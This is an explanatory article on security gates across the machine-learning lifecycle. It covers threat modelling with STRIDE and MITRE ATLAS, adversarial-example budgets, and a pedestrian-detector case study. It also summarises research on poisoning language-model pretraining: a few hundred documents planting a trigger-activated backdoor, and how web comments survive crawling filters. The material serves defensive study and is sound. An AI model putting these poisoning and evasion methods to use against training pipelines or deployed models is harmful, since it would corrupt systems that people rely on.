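# Security gates in the machine-learning lifecycle, from threat modelling to rollback

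## The machine-learning lifecycle, its attacks and what a gate is

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to spot fraudulent payments, and mail providers use them to filter spam. Because the behaviour comes from data, anyone with access to the data, the model file or the inputs has a way to change it. Developers therefore place checks between stages of the work. A security gate is a check with a stated pass condition. Data, models and releases that fail it do not move to the next stage, and a model already in service that fails it is withdrawn.

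### One model, five stages

A bank wants a model to score card payments for fraud (the bank and its figures are invented). It first collects several years of payments, each with an amount, a shop, a time, a distance from the cardholder's home and a label, fraud or honest. Most of the fraud labels come from customers who disputed a charge. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit the scores to the labels as closely as it can. In testing, the bank runs the model on payments that it held back from training, and counts how much fraud the model catches and how many honest customers it wrongly flags. In deployment, the model scores live payments, perhaps only a small share of them at first (a canary release). The bank then monitors the model, because fraudsters change their habits and a model fitted to last year's fraud gradually becomes less accurate.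 At some point the bank retrains it on newer payments or goes back to an earlier version.

The last stage therefore feeds the first, and the payments that fraudsters make today end up in the training data of next year's model.

*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), divides the same loop into nine stages. It starts with planning and gives automated integration, delivery and retraining their own stages. Planning includes threat modelling, in which a team writes down what it is protecting and from whom, often with a checklist such as STRIDE. Five stages are enough to show where the attacks occur.

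### What can go wrong at each stage

The reference work on these attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. An attacker may want to make the system useless (an availability attack), make it give answers that suit the attacker (an integrity attack), or get restricted information out of it (a privacy attack). With generative models, which produce text or images, an attacker may also want to get past the owner's restrictions on their use.

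Data poisoning belongs to the first two stages. The attacker changes the training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues describe several efforts around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mis-train its spam filter and slip later messages past it. A fraudster could try the same on the bank by opening accounts, buying from an accomplice's shop and never disputing a charge. The bank's procedure would then label the payments as honest. Malware detection has the same weakness, because attackers can submit files to a shared platform while outside tools supply the labels.

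Crude poisoning that spoils the whole model tends to show up in ordinary accuracy figures, but a backdoor usually doesn't, because the behaviour the attacker plants appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that started this line of work, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, and the model learned to put any image with the patch in the class they chose. For the bank, the trigger might be a payment of exactly 41.37 at a certain type of shop. The attacker has to reach the system twice, once to plant the backdoor and once to use it, but the model scores every other payment normally, so its test results look fine.

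Once the model is in use, an attacker can target its inputs without changing the model itself. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Most research on these uses mathematical optimisation to find the alteration, but real attackers seem to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. A bank that tests only against optimised attacks could miss these simpler ones.

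Models are also shared as files, and some file formats can run code when a program opens them. A bank that downloads a ready-made model may therefore give an attacker control of its computer before the model has scored any payments. Vassilev and colleagues class malicious code from a model's supplier as a supply-chain attack, and leave break-ins on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. Attackers can also steal information from a model in use by sending it queries, either to build a working imitation of it (model extraction) or to find out whether a person's record was in the training data (membership inference).

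### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its weights and training data. A former employee who kept the bank's model file and training data is one example. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, like a thief with a stolen card who learns only whether each payment went through. Many cases fall in between, and in finance it matters a lot whether the attacker knows how the system turns raw records into the features that the model uses.

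White-box tests show the worst case, including an attacker who has studied the defence itself, so they are useful even if black-box attackers are more realistic. Black-box attackers can still be effective. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the result against the real target.

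Testers also have to specify the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker in the test may make to an input. The attacker may turn an input x into any x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the bars denote a norm, a measure of the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x′.

Suppose the bank's model is very simple:

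score = 3a + 2d − t

Here a is the amount, d the distance from home and t the age of the account, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the bank blocks any payment that scores 2.0 or more. A fraudulent payment with a = 0.6, d = 0.5 and t = 0.6 scores 2.2, so the bank blocks it. A white-box attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 can change each feature by up to 0.05. Knowing the weights, the attacker lowers the amount and distance and raises the account age. The altered payment (0.55, 0.45, 0.65) scores 1.9 and goes through. For a linear score like this, the largest possible shift is the budget ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. Neural networks have no such formula, so testers search for the worst change with methods such as projected gradient descent. The choice of norm also matters, because the same alteration has an ℓ2 length of about 0.087 and would exceed an ℓ2 budget of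 0.05.

A thief cannot make an account older. The attack still works here with t unchanged, giving 1.95, but such a restriction will sometimes make an attack fail. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks carried over from images tend to produce impossible inputs in domains like network traffic, where the features constrain one another. A real thief is also not limited to changes of 0.05 and could halve the amount if that worked better. For payments, a sensible budget is probably a list of the fields an attacker can change, with a limit for each.

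### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any practical size into 256 bits. Even the smallest edit produces an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the bank can record the hash of its training file on the day it screens the data, then compute it again just before training to check that the file hasn't changed.

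Comparing a file's hash with the one recorded at screening can only detect changes made to the file since then. It doesn't detect poisoned data that was already in the file at screening, and an intruder who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can also avoid detection.

A digital signature fixes the weakness of the unprotected note. The bank's head of data holds a private key and uses it to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it. If an intruder swaps the file and writes in a new hash, they can't produce a valid signature for it, so the training server refuses the file. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a free signing tool, for models, but warns that signing helps only if someone verifies the signatures and confirms that they come from the right source. The source matters because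 a stranger's signature can also be mathematically valid.

### From a check to a gate

A check becomes a gate when it has a measure, a threshold, someone with the authority to stop the work, and a record. Before deployment, the bank's gate might require the model to catch at least 90% of the fraud in a month of payments that it did not see in training, and to wrongly block at most 0.5% of the legitimate ones. The head of model risk could refuse the release. A log would record the figures, the date, the name of the person who decided and the hash of the model file.

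A gate needs a threshold so that people don't end up arguing on the evening before launch about whether a result is good enough. It also needs someone who can refuse the release, because otherwise a bad result delays nothing. The log records the model's hash because a pass applies only to the file that was checked. OpenSSF describes an insider who swaps a verified model for a doctored one just before it goes into production, which the pipeline then deploys without detecting the change.

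Published guidance helps more with choosing a gate's measure than with its other parts. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of acceptable risk because it depends so heavily on the application, so the bank has to set its 90% threshold itself. OpenSSF assigns roles, including a product security engineer, to each of its nine stages. But being accountable for a stage doesn't give someone the power to halt it, which the organisation has to grant explicitly.

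Gates can also be blocking or advisory. A blocking gate halts the work until the result passes or an authorised person grants an exception. An advisory gate lets the work continue but raises a warning, which someone must act on to stop anything. OpenSSF's Scorecard rates the security habits of a software project, such as how regularly it updates the libraries it depends on, and the rating is advisory unless a team sets a minimum. Allstar, another OpenSSF tool, enforces rules on a code repository, so that a change without the required review stays out. Hash and signature checks suit blocking gates because the answer is yes or no. An alarm about drifting fraud scores is wrong often enough that most banks would rather have a person look first. But an attacker can exploit this reliance on people. In another of OpenSSF's scenarios, an attacker sends a stream of statistically extreme but harmless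 inputs until the operations staff stop paying attention to the alerts.

Every gate sometimes lets something unsafe through (a false pass) and sometimes holds back something sound (a false stop). Suppose the bank screens one million payment records, 100 of them planted by an attacker, with a filter that flags 90% of the planted records and 1% of the genuine ones. The filter catches 90 planted records, misses 10, and flags 9,999 genuine ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged records are planted. Staff who have to check the flagged records by hand will soon ask for a looser filter, which will miss more planted records.

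Those percentages also overstate how well the gate works, since a tester can measure them only on known attacks. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look very strong and then fail quickly against attacks their designers had not foreseen. Some attacks target the gate itself. An attacker who poisons the test data can get a bad model through its tests. An attacker can also edit a configuration file so that training draws 70% of its data from the less trustworthy of two sources instead of 50%. OpenSSF points out that the standard validation may not flag this change, because each source has already passed its own check.

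### Why a program's tests do not carry over

Gates come from software engineering. For a long time, teams reviewed security only at the end of a release, so a flaw from the first week could survive until deployment, when it was most expensive to fix. DevOps then brought developers and operations staff together and automated releases, and a single late review could no longer keep up. DevSecOps was developed in response, with automatic scans of the code and its libraries as part of everyday work. MLSecOps is an attempt to do the same for machine learning.

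The field is young. In *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024) searched academic and practitioner writing and kept 13 of 60 promising results, only one of them academic. They found no broadly accepted definition of the subject, but they collected 15 risks and 27 recommended practices. Some of the risks are ordinary security problems with well-known remedies, and those specific to machine learning mostly concern data and models.

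Access controls, signatures and scans for vulnerable libraries work on a model file much as they do on any other file, but tests of behaviour are less reliable for models. Suppose the bank's old system had a written rule that blocked payments over 5,000 from accounts less than a month old. A tester could try 4,999 and 5,001, read the line of code, and reasonably expect the system to block 7,200 as well. A large neural network has no such line to read, because its behaviour is spread over thousands or billions of weights. A correct answer on one payment doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a nearly identical one, and adversarial examples exploit this. A model with a backdoor can also pass every test that doesn't contain the trigger.

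For small networks, formal verification can prove that no change within a given budget alters the answer, but the computation required rises steeply with the network's size. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind cryptographers rely on, and that most defences are used because they appear to work. Results also go out of date, because each retraining produces a new model that the bank has to put through the gate again, even if no programmer has changed the code.

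## Threat modelling a pedestrian detector

A team can't set a pass condition for an attack it hasn't thought of, so threat modelling comes before the other gates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* lists four guiding questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, what the team will do about that, and whether the work was good enough. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works through these questions for software that finds pedestrians in camera images, as a self-driving car must do before braking for them.

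SecMLOps is a framework for building security into every stage of a model's life. It gives eight roles their own tasks in planning, design, development and deployment. One of these roles, the SecMLOps engineer, runs security tests and leads the response to incidents.

### Assets and data flow

The detector in the case is VLPD, which another research group published in 2023. Training a detector on whole street scenes normally requires people to label the objects in thousands of pictures. VLPD avoids much of this work by using a pretrained model that links pictures with words to match parts of a street image to the names of the things in it. It treats these matches as provisional labels, called pseudo-labels, and uses them to learn how pedestrians differ from their surroundings.

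Zhang and colleagues sort what needs protecting into data, models and algorithms. The data are the raw images, the visual features the system computes from them, and the pseudo-labels. The models are the pretrained encoders, which turn images and text into lists of numbers, and the detection head, which locates the pedestrians. The algorithms include the one that matches images to words, which they think a team could easily overlook. An attacker who altered it could corrupt the pseudo-labels without changing any images.

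Next the team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system. Camera images and pretrained models are the two external inputs. The images flow into a process that extracts visual features, and a second process matches those features with words to make pseudo-labels. A third process trains the detector, and a fourth runs it on new images. Seven data flows connect the parts, and three data stores hold material between steps. The team asks the same questions about each of these 16 elements.

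### The six STRIDE categories

STRIDE is a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999 and Microsoft later popularised. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat.

Spoofing means passing something off as what it is not. An attacker might slip poisoned pictures in among the genuine camera images, or offer a model with a backdoor as a trustworthy pretrained one. Tampering means altering images, models or data without permission. Repudiation means doing something and being able to deny it later, for example changing the detection code in a process that keeps no log. Information disclosure covers leaks. Zhang and colleagues worry more about the stored models, which a thief could copy or probe for training data, than about the street images. Denial of service means stopping the system from working, for example by cutting off the incoming images. Elevation of privilege means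 gaining more access than one should have, as when an ordinary user's account acquires the right to change the detector's settings.

For each threat, the SecMLOps engineer judged the likelihood from known attack patterns, while colleagues estimated the damage. These are the likelihoods for four of the 16 elements:

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
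|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside images | High | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Pretrained models | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Flow of images into feature extraction | High | High | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Detector in use | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

Only six of the 96 ratings in the full matrix are high, and five of those concern the outside images or the flow that carries them into the system. The team doesn't control the sources of these images, and a mistake here spreads through feature extraction, pseudo-labels and training. Pretrained models also come from outside and can carry backdoors, but Zhang and colleagues rate them medium and don't explain the difference. The reason may be that images keep arriving for as long as the system runs, whereas a team picks a pretrained model once and can take its time choosing.

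The medium rating looks a little low given the survey in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Of the 271 practitioners surveyed, 48.1% said they took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data, while only 6.6% said outsiders could access their training data. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a popular pretrained model doesn't need access to anyone's training data.

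STRIDE also fits machine learning awkwardly in places. Zhang and colleagues put both adversarial examples and poisoned images under spoofing of the image source, so the two attacks share one rating. They need different gates, because poisoning does its damage during training and adversarial examples do theirs during use. The written analysis also describes the detector in use as at high risk from adversarial examples, but the matrix rates that element high only for denial of service. A reader who worked from the matrix alone would add protection against overload and might not test for altered images.

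### From threats to gate rules

Zhang and colleagues turn the analysis into a written security policy. Every deployed model needs a signed record of its training data and settings, and both the data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer must approve each new version. Pretrained models from outside must pass a security check before use. The policy sets numerical criteria for two gates.

To guard against poisoning, the team must keep a "golden dataset" of verified clean samples, equal to at least 10% of the training data. For a training set of 2,975 images, that is about 298, which a few people could check by hand in a day or two. Staff compare incoming data with the golden dataset, and the system quarantines anything that deviates too far until two engineers have looked at it. Grosse and colleagues found that only 18% of practitioners either took more than half of their training data from public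 sources or didn't know the share, so most teams probably have enough data of known origin to build such a set.

The 10% figure fixes only the size of the reference set. The policy does not specify how far new data may deviate from that set, which is what would decide whether a batch passes. A team could therefore follow the 10% rule and still accept any data it liked.

The policy requires a model to keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under two adversarial-example attacks before it goes into production. One is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel once in the direction that most increases the model's error, with a perturbation budget ε of up to 0.03. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each value changes by at most 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, which most people wouldn't notice.

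The other attack is DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model wrong and then goes slightly further. The policy limits it to ξ ≤ 0.03, which is a different kind of limit from the one on the first attack. DeepFool finds a change r and adds (1 + ξ) × r to the image, so ξ only sets how far the change goes past the point where the answer flips. Suppose one image needs a change of length 0.1 and another a change of length 2. With ξ at 0.03, DeepFool changes them by 0.103 and 2.06. Both count as attacks of strength 0.03, although one change is twenty times as large as the other.

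### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on CityPersons, a public set of street scenes from German cities with 2,975 training and 500 validation images. A detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and lowering the threshold finds more pedestrians but raises more false alarms. The researchers measured the log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged on a logarithmic scale over nine thresholds that give from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. A lower rate is better. The figures below are for the "Reasonable" setting, which leaves out people less than 50 pixels tall or more than about a third hidden.

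The poisoning attack moved the labelled centre of a pedestrian to another object, such as a tree or a streetlight, with a probability of 10%. The defended model used early stopping, mixing of patches from different training images, adversarial training (which adds altered images to the training data), and distillation (in which one model learns from another).

| Condition | Miss rate without defences (%) | Miss rate with defences (%) |
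|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| 10% poisoning | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| FGSM | 35.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepFool | 38.4 | 18.1 |
| FGSM with DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 |

The defences reduce performance by 1.5 points on clean images but improve it by far more under attack. Without them, the combined attack makes the detector miss about six pedestrians in ten. The four methods don't seem to matter equally. Zhang and colleagues report that early stopping and adversarial training alone sometimes did as well as the full set or better, although at 15% poisoning the miss rate was about 22% with the full set and about 30% with those two.

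None of the attacks was adaptive, meaning designed to get around these particular defences. The FGSM test is also easier than it may appear, because FGSM takes a single step and the model had been adversarially trained on images from a stronger method that searches in many small steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their three attacks may not represent the full range of threats, but consider them typical of what industry faces.

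The experiment also covers only part of the threat model. The team had rated backdoored pretrained models a medium risk, but it didn't test its checks by planting a backdoor in an encoder, and it didn't test the golden dataset. Zhang and colleagues count patch mixing as a form of input validation, but it only dilutes what is in an image and never inspects or rejects one. The large improvement under poisoning therefore doesn't show whether the 10% rule works.

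### Testing the 80% rule

Zhang and colleagues don't define the "performance" of which a model must keep 80%. The calculations that follow are not theirs.

If performance means 100 minus the miss rate, the undefended detector's clean miss rate of 9.9 gives it a performance of 90.1, and 80% of that is about 72.1. A model would then pass with a miss rate of up to 27.9, nearly three times the baseline. The defended detector would pass, since its worst miss rate in the table, 22.8, leaves it with 86% of baseline performance. Even the undefended detector trained on poisoned labels would pass, at 87%, although it misses more than twice as many pedestrians as the baseline.

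If the rule limits how much the miss rate may grow by requiring the baseline rate to be at least 80% of the rate under attack, the limit falls to 12.4. The defended detector then fails, with miss rates of 14.9 under FGSM and 18.1 under DeepFool. It would fail under FGSM even if the baseline were the defended model's own clean miss rate of 11.4, because the limit would then be about 14.3.

The choice of baseline can also decide whether the detector passes. For heavily hidden pedestrians, the clean miss rate is 39.8 without defences and 41.2 with them, which gives limits of 51.8 and 53.0 under the first definition. The defended detector's miss rate under the combined attack is 52.1, so it passes only if the baseline is the clean miss rate with defences.

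A team could fix all this by writing the limit as a miss rate, for example "no more than 15% in the Reasonable setting under FGSM at ε = 0.03", and adding separate limits for small and partly hidden pedestrians. Choosing the limit is harder. Zhang and colleagues say that their thresholds correspond to their experimental results, so the test requires a level the builders already knew the detector could reach. A carmaker would do better to derive the limit from the number of missed pedestrians it can accept, even if no current model passes.

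### STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS

With STRIDE, analysts consider what could happen to each part of a system. ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American research organisation MITRE, instead lists the methods attackers use against AI systems. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. In both catalogues, tactics are the attacker's aims at each step, and techniques are ways of achieving them.

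Two ATLAS tactics are specific to AI, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. AI Model Access covers the attacker's level of access to the model, from sending queries over the internet to holding the weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model offline. Both would help the pedestrian-detector team, because the STRIDE matrix has no place to record what an attacker knows. A draft NIST taxonomy by Hamin (2026) does include the attacker's knowledge. A sensible team would probably use STRIDE to check that it has covered every part of the system, then ATLAS to find out how people have attacked similar parts.

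An ATLAS mapping can also show where a defence would help most. MITRE (2026) matched attack patterns for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that acts without constant human oversight, to ATLAS techniques and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A gate at one of these chokepoints can block several attacks.

Some entries in ATLAS come from the laboratory, although people often describe it as a catalogue of observed attacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a field for the strength of the evidence behind each technique, where "Feasible" means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. Cunningham (2026), writing for MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, reports that users can now filter by this field. A team with little time could start with the techniques that attackers have already used and leave the "Feasible" ones for later.

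The catalogue also changes quickly, and MITRE now releases new versions monthly. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 66 techniques, and CyberDefenders counted roughly 101 in the May 2026 release. Teams should therefore record which version they used for a threat model and check the threat model against newer versions from time to time.

Even a current catalogue has gaps. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. Those missing from ATLAS included ways to steal commercial language models by querying them and leaks of memorised training data. Some entries may be wrong because a language model extracted threats from more than 300 articles, but a team that relied on ATLAS alone would clearly have missed some known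 attacks.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

FGSM and DeepFool both depend on gradients, which show how each pixel affects the model's error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that threat models built around such attacks leave out what attackers actually do. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also ran the study, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, of a commercial phishing detector whose attackers had cropped or blurred images. Most of the pages that the detector had trouble classifying were unlike anything in its training data.

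The other cases concern the system around the model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the early ones block attacks that rely on sending many queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. Feedback is slow, so an attacker can't easily tell which layer caused a rejection. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-place team submitted first and the winners submitted last. Query counts don't include the time people spend, which real attackers have to weigh.

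Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want threat models to include costs and to describe the whole system. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave a cost in money.

Grosse and colleagues found a similar mismatch in attackers' access. Only 4.1% of their respondents gave outsiders the access to the model and its inputs that a white-box attack needs, against 34.6% for a black-box attack. Most poisoning papers in an earlier review assumed that the attacker could change 10 to 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues estimated that this range matched fewer than 10.7% of respondents. The 10% poisoning in the pedestrian experiment is at the bottom of the range. However, the survey covered only access by outsiders, and about a quarter of respondents skipped at least one access question. An employee or a thief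 with a stolen password could have far more access than these figures suggest.

Physical conditions also make FGSM hard to use against a pedestrian detector. In a talk on attacks against road-sign recognition, Hammel explained that FGSM needs full knowledge of the model and an input that reaches it without a single changed bit. Camera noise, a different angle or different light can undo the attack. To use FGSM on a car, an attacker would have to alter the image after the camera has taken it, and someone with that access to the car's computer could delete the pedestrian from the detector's output instead.

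Larger stickers survive noise better, as Hammel also pointed out, but they exceed the 80% rule's budget. A sticker that changes a dark pixel of 0.2 to a bright one of 0.9 makes a difference of 0.7, more than 20 times the limit of 0.03. A detector could therefore pass the FGSM test and still miss a person in a jacket with a bold printed pattern. The pedestrian team had rightly rated image tampering as a high risk in its threat model, but its gate tested a version of the threat that few people could carry out on a road.

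There are good reasons to keep gradient tests, however. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and attackers seldom explain their methods. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves conclude, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Two later papers on network intrusion detection, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), repeat that nobody has caught a real attacker using gradients, but both rely on earlier work by Apruzzese for this claim, so they add little new evidence.

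An attacker can also find the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random small changes and keeps whichever works best. This is slower than following a gradient, but it needs no access to the weights. Using gradients saves the tester time, and the weakness they find is in the model whether or not a criminal would have found it the same way. The FGSM test is therefore worth keeping, as long as the team adds tests with stickers, blur, dirt on the lens and clothing that the training images don't include.

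Assumptions about attackers' skill may be out of date as well. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the AI company Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, because AI did much of the technical work. These were conventional attacks on computers, and Anthropic could see only its own users. But if AI can write malware for people who couldn't write it themselves, it can probably also run a published attack on an image model for them. The argument that real attackers choose simple methods rests largely on the skill and effort that complex methods require, so a team that accepted it in 2023 should check whether it still holds.

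### Does threat modelling lead to safer models?

Zhang and colleagues compare a detector that has defences with one that has none, so their results measure the effect of the defences, not of threat modelling. They chose adversarial training after a data scientist showed that FGSM could fool the detector, and a team that did not use STRIDE could have done the same. To measure the value of threat modelling, they would have needed to compare similar teams that did and did not use it, then count the flaws found later.

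In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, people who knew more about AI security did not report different levels of outside access to their models and data from people who knew less. The survey measured knowledge and access, not whether a team had written a threat model or acted on it, so this result doesn't show that threat modelling is useless. Many access decisions also depend on the product. A company that sells predictions over the internet has to accept queries from strangers, however well its staff understand the risk.

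## Screening training data for poisoned documents

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from far too much text for anyone to check by hand, as the pedestrian team could with its reference images. Programs called crawlers copy most of that text from the web, where almost anyone can write. Screening is the gate between collecting the text and training on it. To set a pass condition, a developer needs to know how much poisoned text does harm, and until recently researchers usually expressed that amount as a percentage of the training data.

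### The 250-document experiment

Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in what were then the largest experiments of their kind. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

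The researchers studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (or weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set. They trained 72 models in total, repeating each of the eight combinations of model and data three times at each of the three poison levels.

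The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish scores high. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Without the trigger, the models trained on 250 poisoned documents wrote normally.

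The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest training set, which had 260 billion tokens, and 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard 12 billion tokens. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the smaller model's share was about 22 times as large. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the largest set, they would have to plant about 155,000 such documents.

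A filter tuned to percentages therefore misses the attack. An alarm set to go off at 0.1% of the data is more than 600 times too coarse for the largest set. A stricter percentage doesn't solve the problem, because the same percentage admits more documents in a larger training set. A limit of 0.001% of tokens admits about 36 poisoned documents of average length in the smallest set, which is too few for the attack, but about 1,550 in the largest, which is six times as many as the attack needs. Spot checks don't help much either. If the other documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest set holds about 155 million, and an inspector who reads 10,000 of them at random has a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

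The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the trigger, however much clean data comes in between.

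### How far the result reaches

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests that it does. In its experiments on models that carry out tasks as agents, the trigger counted as working on a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. By that measure, it worked on 20% of prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and on at most 1.4% when poison made up 0.01% or 0.0005%. These figures are rough because each comes from a single training run.

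Thirteen billion parameters is also small by current standards. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined language-switching backdoors from pretraining in models of up to 24 billion parameters. Somewhat larger models can evidently acquire these backdoors, but the study examined how the trigger works inside the model, not how few documents are needed to implant it.

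A backdoor may also fade with further training. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They also simulated safety training with 2,000 examples in which the model answers German questions in English, which brought the rate almost to zero. But those examples targeted the exact behaviour they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker wants couldn't write them.

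### Does poison get into the training set?

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, which a real attacker usually can't do. An attacker might instead change the web pages behind a dataset's fixed links, or add text to pages that crawlers are likely to copy. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text from public comment sections would survive as far as training. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

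P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

For the first factor, the researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4%. For the other two, they put test comments into stored copies of pages rather than posting on real sites. The software that reduces a web page to plain text kept 71.9% of the comments. Simple rules on length, repetition and similar features then passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, a language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters let through about 5.5%, so the result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

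At that rate, an attacker would have to attempt about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it feasible with automation. But when they applied the same method to online advertising, they found no text advertisements in more than a million ad slots on stored pages.

The estimate of 190,000 pages is rough and could be too high or too low. It treats the pages as a random draw from the archive, so 97% of them have no comments. An attacker who skipped those would need about 6,300. But in a larger count, only about 23% of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account, and the estimate leaves out moderators and spam protection that can't be seen in the stored pages. It also covers only the filters used for the open dataset Dolma 3.

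A bigger problem is that the calculation combines two different kinds of poison. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Two hundred and fifty such comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the tokens in the same number of backdoor documents. The comments were also fluent questions and answers, which a quality classifier is probably less likely to remove than random tokens. Graf and colleagues have therefore shown that strangers' text can reach the training data in quantity, but not that 190,000 attempts would plant the gibberish backdoor.

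Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. This seems to be a good defence against strange strings but a poor one against propaganda. In other experiments, only 1.2% of the gibberish poisons were still recognisable after rewriting, which would leave about 3 of 250. Trigger phrases meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7% of documents, but claims in ordinary English that one company is better than its rival survived in 65.3%.

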